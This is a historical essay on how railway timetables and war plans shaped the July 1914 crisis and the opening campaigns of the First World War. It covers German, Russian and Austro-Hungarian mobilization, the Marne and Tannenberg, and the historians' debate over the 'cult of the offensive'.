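Schlieffen became chief of the German general staff in 1891, a year after the Kaiser had let a treaty with Russia lapse. Russia then allied itself with France, so Schlieffen had to plan for a war on two fronts. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) explains that he hoped to fight the two enemies one after the other. He thought each war had to be short, since no state could afford the billions needed to keep millions of soldiers in a long one. To win quickly, he wanted to attack the enemy's flanks as well as its front, as Hannibal had done to the Romans at Cannae. He tested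 the idea in war games and field exercises with his officers. In the winter of 1905–06, as he retired, he wrote a memorandum on how to defeat France. The western army would swing through the Low Countries and around the French border fortresses to destroy the French army within weeks.

In the 2017 forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues), the historian Marc Trachtenberg points out that with such a plan Germany could not wait while Russia prepared. Waiting would have forced it to divide its army between the two fronts and give up any hope of a quick victory in the west.

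Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army major, has argued since 1999 that the Schlieffen plan was never a war plan. In his view, Schlieffen's memorandum was a plea for a bigger army, because it included divisions that Germany did not have, and his real plans relied on counter-attacks near the frontier. He thinks officers invented the plan after the war to blame Moltke the Younger for spoiling a certain victory.

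Zuber had some reason for suspicion. General Hermann von Kuhl wrote in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would inevitably have led to victory if the army had kept to it. The Reichsarchiv, the state archive that dominated German research on the war, restricted access to the files, and an air raid destroyed the army's archive in 1945. But in 1934 the Reichsarchiv's Wolfgang Foerster, himself a defender of Schlieffen, refused to publish a memorandum that Schlieffen had written in 1912. Foerster feared that it would damage Germany's position on war guilt, because Schlieffen had wanted to march through the Netherlands. So Schlieffen certainly believed in the wide swing, though this does not prove that the army had adopted it. The historians Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross argue that it had, in replies to Zuber published in the book that Ehlert and colleagues edited, and most specialists have sided with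 them. Gross uses newly found sources, and the book prints the German deployment plans from 1893 to 1914. The dispute matters less for July 1914 than for Schlieffen's reputation, because Moltke sent seven of Germany's eight armies west whatever Schlieffen had intended.

Until 1913 the general staff also kept up a plan to send most of the army east against Russia. It dropped the plan with the mobilization year that began on 1 April 1913. Moltke was sure that France would join any war between Germany and Russia, so the eastern plan took his officers months of work each year for a war they did not expect to fight. The railways did not force him to drop it, since the staff had prepared both plans for years on much the same lines. But after April 1913, if the Kaiser wanted to fight Russia alone, his army had no current timetable for it.

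Moltke had also changed the western plan by leaving the Netherlands out of the march, so that Germany could go on importing goods through a neutral neighbour if the war dragged on. His two northernmost armies, nearly 600,000 men, therefore had to pass through a narrow strip of Belgium south of the Dutch border. Liège, ringed by twelve forts, stood in the middle of the strip, and the main railway from Aachen into Belgium ran through the city. If the Belgians had time to strengthen the forts and wreck the tunnels and bridges, the northern wing would stall at the start.

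Moltke planned to take Liège by surprise with six brigades, which would attack in the first days of mobilization without waiting for their reservists. German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August, the third day of mobilization, and attacked the city on the night of 5 August. They captured it on 7 August but needed heavy guns and another nine days to take the last forts.

In principle, Russia and France could mobilize their armies, concentrate them and then wait. The French even pulled their troops ten kilometres back from the German border to show that they intended no attack, as HistoryNet notes. Under Moltke's plan, however, Germany had to invade a neutral country before it had finished concentrating its army. The gap between the Netherlands and the Ardennes and the position of Liège were facts of geography, but Moltke chose to go through that gap and to open it by surprise.

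It is hard to establish fully how much the German government knew about the war plan, because the records of Schlieffen's talks with the Foreign Office burned with the army archive. Gerhard Ritter, the historian who published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956, mostly blamed the politicians, who he thought had accepted the plan without objecting to it or properly discussing its political consequences. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, knew that the army would march through Belgium, but the general staff kept the surprise attack on Liège secret from him until 31 July. Two days earlier, in the memorandum that appears in English as Moltke (1914), *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, the chief of staff had pressed him to find out quickly whether Russia and France would risk war, since Germany's military position was worsening daily. So for most of the crisis, Bethmann Hollweg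 believed he would have more time after mobilization than Moltke's plan allowed.

### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

On the afternoon of 1 August the Kaiser signed the order for general mobilization. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London. Lichnowsky had understood Grey to be offering to keep both Britain and France neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that the whole army could now go east.

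Moltke refused. In the version of their exchange on the group blog Chicago Boyz (2018), which follows Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August*, he tells the Kaiser that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the arrangements had taken a whole year. The Kaiser replies that Moltke's uncle, the victor of 1866 and 1870, would have answered differently. Moltke later wrote that he had warned the Kaiser to expect a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies, not an army.

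They agreed on a compromise in which the army would concentrate in the west as planned and the Kaiser could send troops east afterwards. The Kaiser also ordered a halt to the advance into Luxembourg, which was due to begin that evening. Then he telegraphed George V that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand the mobilization, but that he would use his troops elsewhere if the British guaranteed French neutrality. According to Weapons and Warfare, the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, meanwhile asked the German ambassador in Paris to keep France quiet for the time being. Late that evening George V answered that there must have been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead.

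General Hermann von Staabs, who had headed the general staff's railway section before the war, learned of this exchange only afterwards and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published a book of charts and tables, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), to prove Moltke wrong. According to HistoryNet's summary, he claimed the railways could have carried four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days.

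Staabs was defending his own service, so his figures need checking. If a corps of 40,000 men filled 140 trains, a million men would fill 3,500. Moving them in ten days would take 350 trains a day, or about six double-track lines at full capacity, not counting the last trains' travel time. Carrying ammunition and food as well would double the number of trains and lines needed. The army used thirteen lines for its main movement in the west, but in 1914 the general staff thought the eastern network too weak and was planning new trunk lines there. So the claim looks plausible for the men and their equipment, but doubtful for the supplies they would need to fight for long.

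Staabs's proposal also differed from what the Kaiser had asked for. The Kaiser wanted the whole army in the east, but Staabs proposed to send four of the seven western armies and leave three facing France. Germany would still have fought on two fronts, with more of its strength shifted east. Staabs also had years to draw up his tables, while Moltke had to answer the Kaiser in one evening.

Still, Moltke described his position as more fixed than it was. The first day of mobilization was 2 August. When he spoke to the Kaiser, most regiments were still in their home garrisons waiting for their reservists, and the main movement to the frontier was several days away, so he would not have had to turn round trains full of soldiers. But he had no timetable for sending those trains east, because the last one had expired sixteen months earlier by his own decision. He could perhaps have delayed the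 whole concentration while officers revised the old plan, but that would have given France and Russia the days that his strategy depended on saving.

The Kaiser had commanded this army for twenty-six years, yet his request suggests that he did not understand what ending the eastern plan had meant, or that nobody had clearly explained it to him.

### Russia's four districts

Russian planners had two variants of their war plan, both for the same war. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, traces them to a dispute over strategy. The 1910 plan was defensive and kept the armies well back from the frontier. General Mikhail Alekseev criticized it severely and wanted to attack Austria-Hungary instead, taking Budapest and then Vienna. General Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster-general, wanted to attack East Prussia while most of the German army was in France. In early 1912 the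 generals agreed to make both attacks.

Variant A covered a war in which Germany attacked France first. Four Russian armies would attack Austria-Hungary and two would attack Germany. Variant G covered a German attack on Russia, in which case one of the four armies would move to the German front. Russia had no variant for a war with Austria-Hungary alone.

On 24 July 1914, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted a partial mobilization. Russia would mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts, but not Warsaw or the other districts facing Germany, to show Berlin that it meant Germany no harm. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the general staff for less than five months, told the ministers that he could do it.

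General Sergei Dobrorolsky, Russia's head of mobilization, objected the same day. In his memoir, he wrote that the plans included no partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and that improvising one would have fatal results for the whole army if general mobilization followed a few days later. He wrote the memoir in exile in Belgrade after the civil war, and Frantz's *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914* soon summarized it for German readers.

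Frantz, an archivist at the Reichsarchiv, explained two of the reasons. Many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts would assemble inside the Warsaw district, on the Prussian border or the northern border of Galicia, the Austrian province that the Russians meant to invade. The line where the Russian armies would gather against Austria-Hungary also began in the Warsaw district, at Ivangorod and Lublin. Without that district, they could attack Galicia only from the east and would have to unload at unprepared stations.

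The reservists were a worse problem. Most of the men called up in the Moscow and Kazan districts would join regiments elsewhere. A reservist from Kazan might belong to a regiment near Warsaw. If Russia mobilized only the four districts, his regiment would stay at peacetime strength, and officers would have to hold him in a depot or send him to a different regiment. If general mobilization came three days later, his own regiment would need him, but the trains to carry him there might be on the way to the Austrian front.

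The partial plan covered thirteen corps, and French officers estimated that a Russian corps needed about 130 trains, so the movement would have taken about 1,690. Even if all eight Russian lines to the frontier had had two tracks and carried nothing else, they could have moved only 256 trains a day, and the movement would have taken more than six days. If Russia had ordered general mobilization during that time, the lines would already have been full of trains running to a different timetable.

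But Dobrorolsky's account became less absolute over time. Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as Provocation?"), notes that he returned to the Soviet Union in 1925 and published a new version in 1929. In it he wrote that Russia could technically have mobilized the four districts without delay. The danger, he wrote, lay in a general mobilization afterwards, and he had thought war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary most likely because they were close allies. Tarasov also warns that Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one soldier who had known from the start that Russia could not avoid war with Germany.

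Russia's difficulty with partial mobilization came partly from sparse railways and long distances, which no staff officer could change in 1914. But it also came from the planners' decision to fill regiments in one district with reservists from another, a practice they had already decided to end. According to Dobrorolsky, they intended each district to be able to mobilize by itself by the end of 1914. With that reform in place, Sazonov might have had the limited measure he wanted, but the crisis came a few months too early.

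The Tsar changed his orders twice in two days, and Frantz gives the times from Dobrorolsky's account.

- 29 July, morning: Yanushkevich gave Dobrorolsky an order for general mobilization, signed by the Tsar, with 30 July as the first day. Dobrorolsky spent the day collecting the signatures of three ministers.
- 29 July, about 9:30 p.m.: Dobrorolsky was at the telegraph office and the clerks were ready to send the order. Yanushkevich telephoned to stop it. The Tsar had decided on partial mobilization instead.
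- 29 July, about midnight: The order for partial mobilization went out.
- 30 July, afternoon: Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich to say that the Tsar had agreed to general mobilization. Dobrorolsky puts the call at about 1 p.m., though other accounts place it some three hours later.
- 30 July, shortly after 6 p.m.: The order for general mobilization went out.

The ministers who signed on the 29th were reluctant. Tarasov repeats Dobrorolsky's story that the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, was praying in his office, and that the navy minister, Ivan Grigorovich, could not believe the order and said the fleet was in no state to fight Germany.

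The Tsar cancelled general mobilization that night after a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser. He told Yanushkevich that he took full responsibility and that the soldiers had done everything they could to dissuade him. Stopping it was easy because none of the telegrams ordering it had left the office. But earlier that day Yanushkevich had notified Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization, and Frantz assumes that the other districts received the same notice. General Scheidemann, a corps commander at Grodno, mobilized his corps on the 30th, probably because of such a notice.

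Partial mobilization then lasted about eighteen hours. That was too short for the confusion Dobrorolsky had predicted to develop, so nobody can say whether it would have been as bad as he expected.

On 30 July Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov with a political argument. He said that if Russia were committed to a partial mobilization, the Kaiser could extract a promise of neutrality from France, then declare war on Russia while it was unprepared. The argument depended on Germany wanting a war. Frantz, writing for Germans who rejected the charge of war guilt, objected that Dobrorolsky never justified the belief that it did. Frantz added that the Russian general staff must have known Germany would respond to general mobilization by fighting at once.

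In *July 1914*, the historian Sean McMeekin makes the harsher charge that Russia's partial mobilization was a diplomatic trick to convince France and especially Britain that Russia had given Germany no excuse for war. According to Tarasov, McMeekin holds that partial mobilization was never feasible without the Warsaw railway junction, and that Kokovtsov had pointed this out as early as November 1912. But Dobrorolsky later said that the four districts could mobilize without delay, and Sazonov kept backing partial mobilization for several days, both of which count against a deliberate trick. The simpler explanation is that Yanushkevich promised the ministers something his staff had not prepared, and took until 30 July to undo the promise.

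Russia's partial mobilization had some of the effect in Berlin that Sazonov had hoped for. According to Trachtenberg in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Bethmann Hollweg gave up his hope of confining the war to Serbia only when he learned of it on 29 July. At three o'clock the next morning, he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Grey had also warned the Germans on the 29th that Britain would probably fight, so the Russian measure may only partly explain his change of position. By the evening of the 30th, Russia had replaced partial mobilization with general mobilization.

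### Austria-Hungary's reserve army

Austria-Hungary had planned for more flexibility than either Germany or Russia. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had divided the army into three groups. About twenty-eight infantry divisions would always face Russia and about eight would always face Serbia. The remaining twelve, most of the Second Army, were a reserve that would go south to help crush Serbia if it fought alone, or north-east to Galicia if Russia fought too.

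According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), Conrad had said repeatedly that he had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would enter the war. Until then, the railways could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time.

The deadline worked well if Russia decided early. But the war was more likely to begin with Serbia alone, and Russia might join only once that campaign was under way. Conrad would then have fewer than thirty divisions for the great offensive against Russia that he had promised Moltke, and he would have to bring troops back from the south. Weapons and Warfare points out that few railways linked the two fronts and that it was risky to break off a campaign against Serbia halfway. The general staff had not decided before 1914 what it would do in that case. According to Rauchensteiner, early preparations for a rapid strike on Serbia had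 not allowed for another power intervening.

In 1914 Vienna learned of Russia's mobilization before Conrad's own deadline, the fifth day of mobilization. Austria-Hungary's partial mobilization against Serbia began on 28 July, so the fifth day was 1 August. Russia announced a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary on 29 July, and Vienna learned of Russia's general mobilization on 31 July.

Conrad kept the reserve going south on the advice of the railway office's chief, Colonel Straub, and his deputy, Major Emil Ratzenhofer, who opposed turning it round. On 31 July the Second Army's commander, General Eduard von Böhm-Ermolli, learned to his surprise that his troops would still go to Syrmia, on the Serbian border. According to Rauchensteiner, only the corps from Graz and parts of the corps from Leitmeritz were to go straight to Galicia. Conrad still hoped to beat Serbia quickly enough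 for the rest to reach Galicia in time.

Rauchensteiner is certain that the railways could have stopped the trains and redirected them. That would have put the troops in position against Russia at least a week sooner, and the actual delay was far longer. He adds that crowds had just sent these regiments off with flags, flowers and brass bands, and nobody wanted them to reappear at the same stations a few days later.

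The Second Army spent more than two weeks on the Serbian border, where part of it was drawn into the fighting, but that was too little time to defeat Serbia. It began leaving for Galicia on 18 August, and its first divisions arrived in the last week of the month, after the major battles there had started and too late to save the front against Russia.

Officers and historians later argued over whether the railways or Conrad had failed. Tunstall (1996), in *The Habsburg Command Conspiracy*, blames Conrad, arguing that his plans had decided the opening campaigns before any soldier boarded a train. Tunstall also accuses Austrian writers of falsifying the history afterwards. Much of the technical case for the railway office came from Ratzenhofer, one of the officers who had given the advice. Tunstall's notes list five articles that Ratzenhofer published on the mobilization and deployment between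 1927 and 1936. He may have been right about the state of the lines, but he had as much reason as Staabs to defend his department.

Austria-Hungary's civilian leaders had heard more about their army's limits than Germany's civilian leaders had heard about theirs. They knew about Conrad's deadline, and Berchtold answered the Russian partial mobilization by calling for full mobilization in both Austria-Hungary and Germany. Germany's generals were less well informed about their ally. Trachtenberg finds the lack of coordination between the two armies astounding. The armies had made only loose agreements in 1909, and in 1914 Moltke waited until the last minute to ask Austria-Hungary to put its main strength against Russia and not scatter it on Serbia, which the Austrians refused to do.

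## Did railways help the attacker or the defender?

Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all planned to open the war by attacking. Recent history seemed to favour this, because Prussia had assembled its armies by train faster than its enemies in 1866 and 1870 and won both times. In August and September 1914, however, railways helped armies defending their own territory more than they helped the invaders.

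### The cult of the offensive

Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder both wrote about this mismatch in the summer 1984 issue of *International Security*. *The Cult of the Offensive*, the title of Van Evera's (1984) article, was his name for the belief, common before 1914, that attackers held the advantage. He listed railways, along with repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire, among the inventions that had strengthened defenders. European officers had seen what such weapons did in the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, but they kept preparing to attack.

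Ferdinand Foch, a leading French military theorist, ignored the defenders' cover when he used arithmetic to argue that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus rises to 10,000. But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets, and they do it while crossing open ground. If a man in a trench is a fifth as easy to hit, the attackers' 20,000 bullets hit only as many men as 4,000 would in the open, while the defenders fire 10,000.

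Van Evera thought such errors made war more likely. If attacking is easy, a small lead in troops wins a lot of ground, so a state gains more by mobilizing or striking first. It also has more reason to fear a slow decline in its relative strength, to seize territory as a buffer, to gamble in diplomacy and to hide its plans.

*Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (Knowledge Should Be Free, 2021) summarizes Snyder's article, which starts from the same mismatch. Defensive weapons should have made Europe very stable, but offensive doctrines left every state afraid of invasion. In his book *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder looks for the causes of these doctrines inside each army. French officers used the offensive to defend a professional army against politicians who preferred to rely on reservists. German planners persuaded themselves that the quick victory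 they needed was possible, and Russian planners settled their rivalry by planning to do too much.

Much of Van Evera's evidence is quotations, and some of it is weak. He took several of the fiercest German quotations from *Conquest and Kultur*, a collection the American government printed in 1917 as war propaganda. He concedes that most of the talk of expansion came from hawks.

Lieber (2007) argued in *The New History of World War I* that the Germans had not misjudged modern war. In his view, they provoked the war to dominate the continent and knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. According to a 2021 summary by Knowledge Should Be Free, also titled *The New History of World War I*, he relied heavily on the historian Stig Förster. The elder Moltke, for example, had expected railways to let every country assemble its army as quickly as Germany had in 1870, which would help defenders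 and prevent anyone from repeating that victory. Later staff officers wanted their first attacks to win as much ground as possible before a war of attrition set in.

Lieber also adopted Zuber's claim about the Schlieffen plan, which most specialists reject. Lieber's point about the long war has held up better. In *Imagined War*, a survey of recent research, Morgan-Owen (2025) finds little support for the idea that leaders on any side agreed that the war would be short. He also reads Joffre's attacks of August 1914 as limited, meant to hold German troops in the west while Russia invaded East Prussia. Van Evera, by contrast, quotes Joffre as saying in 1912 that the French army knew no law but the offensive.

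There was disagreement within the German army too. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, the younger Moltke did not share Schlieffen's confidence and came to expect a long war even if the plan went ahead. Van Evera cites the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin, who reported during the July crisis that the general staff expected to beat France in four weeks. An officer could believe that and still fear years of war with Russia and Britain. Morgan-Owen suggests that German planners wanted a fast campaign because of this fear. Lieber shows that many of them understood the dangers but still staked everything on attack.

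### Marching away from the railhead

Railways helped whichever army assembled faster at the frontier, whether it planned to invade or defend. Beyond the frontier, an invader's troops walked, and wagons or lorries carried their supplies from the railhead. A retreating defender moved towards his own depots on lines that still worked, and could wreck the track behind him.

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, used railways as one of four test cases and concluded that technology only occasionally favours either side. *War and the Engineers*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Lieber's later book, credits him with showing that faster movement can serve defensive as well as offensive aims. The reviewer also notes that Lieber, unlike Van Evera, separates technology from organization and doctrine. That separation is hard to maintain for railways, because an army can't use a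 locomotive without track, staff and a timetable, and an invader could bring none of these across the border intact.

In 1914 the Belgians damaged their railways to keep the Germans from using them. *Damaged railway line in Belgium, 1914* (Rickard, 2014) shows a photograph of one damaged stretch near Landen, between Liège and Brussels. According to Roads to the Great War (2020), barely 15 per cent of the Belgian network was working a month after the occupation, though the Germans had put 26,000 men on repairs. German planners had expected to find wrecked railways in Belgium and northern France, according to *Trucks*, an account of German motor transport.

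The German First Army, on the outer edge of the western advance, had the farthest to go. According to *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, it marched 155 kilometres from Liège through Brussels to Mons by 23 August, 165 more by 30 August, and another 110 to the Marne by 5 September. That is 430 kilometres in about twenty days, almost exactly the 22 kilometres a day in German field regulations.

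The German railheads fell behind the leading troops, by up to 80 miles (130 kilometres) according to Roads to the Great War and up to 100 miles (160 kilometres) according to Brewminate's *Supply and Logistics in World War I*. If the railhead and the army both started from Liège, the lower figure implies that the railhead advanced 300 kilometres while the infantry marched 430. The railhead would have moved about 15 kilometres a day, and the gap would have grown by 6 or 7 kilometres a day. Repair crews could keep up this pace with so little of the network working because they needed to reopen only a line or two for each army.

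Horse-drawn wagons could not keep troops supplied across a gap of 130 kilometres. At 22 kilometres a day, a wagon column needed about six days to reach the troops and six to return. A heavy column of 62 wagons carried about 55 tons, so it delivered fewer than five tons a day on average. Each wagon had two horses, and each horse ate ten kilograms a day. Unless they found fodder along the road, the teams would have eaten 15 tons on the round trip, more than a quarter of the load. An army corps had 16,250 horses of its own, which at the same rate needed some 160 tons of fodder a day.

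Lorries could deliver much more than horse columns. *Trucks* lists a load of 102 tons and an average speed of 30 kilometres an hour for a column of seventeen lorries with trailers. If it made the round trip every two days, it delivered as much as eleven horse columns. But Germany mobilized only about 4,000 motor vehicles for the whole army, including staff cars, and van Creveld estimates in *Supplying War* that about 60 per cent of the lorries had broken down by the time of the Marne.

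Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* summarizes van Creveld's argument that the Germans in 1914 took most of their food from the countryside but couldn't forage for shells, so they depended on railways more than the armies of 1870 had. An infantry battalion needed fifteen wagons and carts in 1914, up from four in 1870, and van Creveld found that congested roads were the army's main supply problem early in the campaign.

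### Joffre's trains and the Marne

After his own offensives failed, Joffre ordered a new army on 25 August to gather on his left, near Amiens. Some of its men came from Alsace, at the other end of the front, roughly 500 kilometres away. Marching that far at the German pace would take twenty-three days. By rail, a corps filling 140 trains on one double-track line would take about three days: two and a third for all the trains to leave, and another seventeen hours for the last one to arrive. In that time the German infantry could march about 66 kilometres.

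The new force became the Sixth Army, under General Michel-Joseph Maunoury. It fell back on Paris as the Germans advanced, and Joffre kept sending it troops. The famous Paris taxis carried only a few thousand French soldiers to the battle on 6 and 7 September. By 10 September, trains had moved about twenty infantry divisions and three cavalry divisions from the eastern frontier to the French centre and left.

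On 23 August the three German armies on the right wing had about 24 divisions against about 17 Allied ones. By 6 September, the same number of German divisions faced about 41. Troops brought by train from the east account for only some of the increase, because the retreat had also drawn British and French units closer together and towards Paris.

On 5 September the Sixth Army struck the exposed western flank of the German First Army. General Alexander von Kluck, the First Army's commander, turned his corps west to meet the attack, opening a gap of about 40 kilometres between his army and the neighbouring Second Army. British and French troops advanced into the gap, and on 9 September the German right wing began to retreat.

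Historians disagree about how much supply contributed to the defeat. In the paper *An Analysis of the Schlieffen War Plan*, Petersen, a US Marine Corps officer, blames the plan's inadequate logistics. Van Creveld doubted that shortages lost the battle, but thought even a victorious German army would soon have stopped because it was exhausted and far from its railheads. The course of the battle fits his view. Kluck's men were tired and often hungry, but they could still march and fight hard, and they retreated because enemy troops were on their flank and in the gap.

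Moltke tried to match Joffre's move. On 5 September he ordered troops from Alsace to his right wing, but their trains had to go round through Belgium and they arrived after the battle. The French trains ran behind the front, on a network centred on Paris.

### Tannenberg

In the east, Germany was the defender. Russia invaded East Prussia with two armies separated by the Masurian Lakes, General Paul von Rennenkampf's from the east and General Alexander Samsonov's from the south. Together they clearly outnumbered the German Eighth Army of about 150,000 men. Zhilinsky, who had promised the French an attack by the fifteenth day and now commanded both armies, pressed them to advance before their supply services were ready. Before the war, some Russian generals had doubted they could invade East Prussia at all because, as Morgan-Owen notes, they lacked the railways to support long supply lines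 there. Russian trains also couldn't run on the narrower German tracks.

After a defeat at Gumbinnen on 20 August, the German commander, General Maximilian von Prittwitz, spoke of retreating behind the Vistula. Moltke replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg, whose chief of staff was Erich Ludendorff. The Eighth Army's staff had already prepared a move against Samsonov. One corps went by train from near Königsberg to his western flank, while two others marched south against his eastern flank. Little more than a cavalry division stayed to watch Rennenkampf. Between 26 and 30 August the Germans surrounded much of Samsonov's army and took about 90,000 prisoners.

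The battle is a standard example of interior lines, where one side can move forces between fronts over shorter routes than its enemy. The Germans could bring most of one army against each Russian army in turn, but the Russians had to go round the lakes to help one another. The Germans also needed Rennenkampf to advance slowly, because he could have caught their corps from behind if he had hurried south. They knew he was doing so because the Russians sent orders by radio without coding them.

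Germany also had interior lines between France and Russia, but over much greater distances. In late August Moltke sent two corps from his right wing in the west to East Prussia. They were still travelling when the Germans won at Tannenberg, and they missed the Marne as well.

### The race to the sea

In mid-September the retreating Germans dug in behind the river Aisne. Each side then tried to get around the other's northern flank in a series of battles, the so-called race to the sea. By then the Germans had repaired some of the track in the territory they occupied, so both sides could send troops north by rail.

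The Allies still had the better rail network. German troops from Lorraine had to make a long detour, mainly on one line through Belgium that carried about forty trains a day. Moving one corps took 140 trains, which filled the line for three and a half days. The French opened an attack near the Somme on 22 September with troops brought from Lorraine, and the Germans brought up enough men to stop them. Much the same happened around Arras in early October. The British army moved from the Aisne to Flanders that month, and the front reached the Belgian coast, leaving no open flank. Fighting around Ypres went on until late November.

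Brewminate describes how the front settled between two trunk railways. The German one ran from Flanders through Lille and the Ardennes, and the Allied one from the Channel ports through Amiens and Paris to Lorraine. Each side could feed millions of men all year round. When one side attacked, the other could usually bring in reserves by train before the attackers, advancing on foot, could break through.

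The German offensive of March 1918 followed this pattern. *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* gives its advance as 60 kilometres in fifteen days, or 4 kilometres a day, compared with 22 kilometres a day in 1914. Railways explain only part of the difference. By 1918 a German division had one horse for every eight men instead of one for every four, and four horses pulled a field gun instead of six. The British also fought hard as they withdrew.

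### Crisis stability

If leaders had trusted railways to protect a defender, they would have had less reason to hurry in July 1914, because a state that mobilized a day or two late would have lost some ground but probably not the war. On 29 July Joffre told the French cabinet that, once German preparations had begun, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory, a little less than a day's march, for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The Germans came within about 50 kilometres of Paris, and France survived because Joffre could bring up more divisions by rail than the Germans could bring on foot.

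Van Evera's explanation fits this part of the crisis well. Leaders can prepare and hurry as if a technology favoured attackers when it actually favours defenders. But even leaders who correctly predict who would win can have reason to hurry. The ground that France gave up in 1914 included much of its coal and iron, and the Germans held most of it for four years, so a French minister who had foreseen the Marne would still have wanted to mobilize early. Germany had more room to wait. Tannenberg showed that it could defend a frontier with few troops and good railways, and the elder Moltke had planned after 1871 to stand on the defensive in the west. But German planners in 1914 feared that a long defensive war would wear their country down.

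Evidence from other wars gives Van Evera's general theory only partial support, and *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) calls the European record "decidedly mixed". In the theory's favour, the great powers have kept the peace with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons, which make conquest very hard, and neighbours have fought far more often than distant states. But Lieber concluded from four cases that beliefs about whether technology favours attack or defence have little effect on the likelihood of war. If he is right, Germany might have attacked in 1914 even if its generals had expected the railways to favour France.

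## Why did Russia's early preparations alarm Germany?

Russia's general mobilization began on 31 July 1914, but the Russian army had been preparing since the 26th. German officers noticed almost at once. Their war plan could succeed only if Russia mobilized slowly, so even modest Russian preparations worried them.

### The Period Preparatory to War

On 24 July the Russian Council of Ministers met to discuss Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. Sazonov reported that the demands looked quite unacceptable to Serbia, according to the council's journal in the World War I Document Archive's *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914). The ministers resolved to stand by Serbia even if it meant war, and asked the Tsar for authority to mobilize four military districts if events called for it. They also told the finance minister to reduce the state's deposits in Germany and Austria-Hungary. But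 they advised Serbia not to resist an invasion alone and to leave its fate to the great powers. Poincaré, the French president, thought this advice an "abdication".

The next day the Tsar held a second meeting at Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp outside St Petersburg, where he approved the ministers' decisions and ordered the Period Preparatory to War to begin on 26 July. This was a stage between peace and mobilization. A commission under General Aleksandr Lukomsky, then the head of mobilization, had drafted its rules by May 1912, and the Tsar approved them in March 1913. As Sergeev explains, the drafters assumed that a spell of diplomatic tension came before every war, and they wanted the army to use it. Before the period could start, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs had to agree that war was inevitable. A special cabinet meeting then examined their decision, and the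 Tsar had the last word. The ministers of 1914 do not seem to have applied the first requirement strictly, since Sazonov went on negotiating for days.

The rules covered tasks that would otherwise delay mobilization. Regiments returned from their summer camps to their garrisons, where their reservists would join them. Commanders stopped leave. Units near the frontier drew their war equipment and had their horses shod, and they could take up covering positions under the pretext of manoeuvres. Officials could call up some reservists for "training". Railway staff repaired track and laid in supplies, and the navy prepared to close the harbours. At Krasnoe Selo the army also commissioned its officer cadets early.

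The preparatory period covered all of European Russia, including the districts facing Germany, which the partial mobilization Sazonov wanted would have left out. The garrisons around Warsaw and Vilna therefore prepared along with those around Kiev.

Russia tried to keep its early preparations secret. Sir George Buchanan, the British ambassador, had warned Sazonov on 25 July that Germany would probably declare war at once if Russia mobilized. On the 26th Germany instructed its ambassador to say that even preparatory steps would force it to mobilize. Sazonov therefore had an innocent reason for secrecy, which was to keep Germany calm while diplomats talked.

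Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, is less charitable. He argues that the Russians would have acted openly if they had thought the steps harmless, and that they wanted to get as far as possible before Germany reacted. He cites a Russian document of November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to "lull to sleep as much as possible the enemy's fears". The document was twenty months old by July 1914 and is weak evidence of what Sazonov intended. But on 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Turner, in *Russian mobilization 1914*, adds that the Russian and French staffs both knew the outline of the Schlieffen plan. They must have understood how much a few days mattered to Germany.

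### The other capitals

Every other great power that went to war that summer took early steps too.

| | First steps | What they were | General mobilization ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26 July | Period Preparatory to War | 30 July |
| France | 25–26 July | recall of officers, end of leave | 1 August |
| Germany | 28–29 July | return of troops from training grounds, guards on railways | 1 August |
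| Austria-Hungary | 25 July | order for partial mobilization against Serbia | 31 July |
| Britain | 26 July | cancelled dispersal of the fleet | 4 August (army) |

Austria-Hungary held back some military preparations to hide its intentions. In early July Conrad discovered that many of his soldiers were at home on harvest leave. He stopped granting new leave but let the absent men finish theirs, because a mass recall would have alerted other governments. He and the war minister then went on holiday to make the situation look normal.

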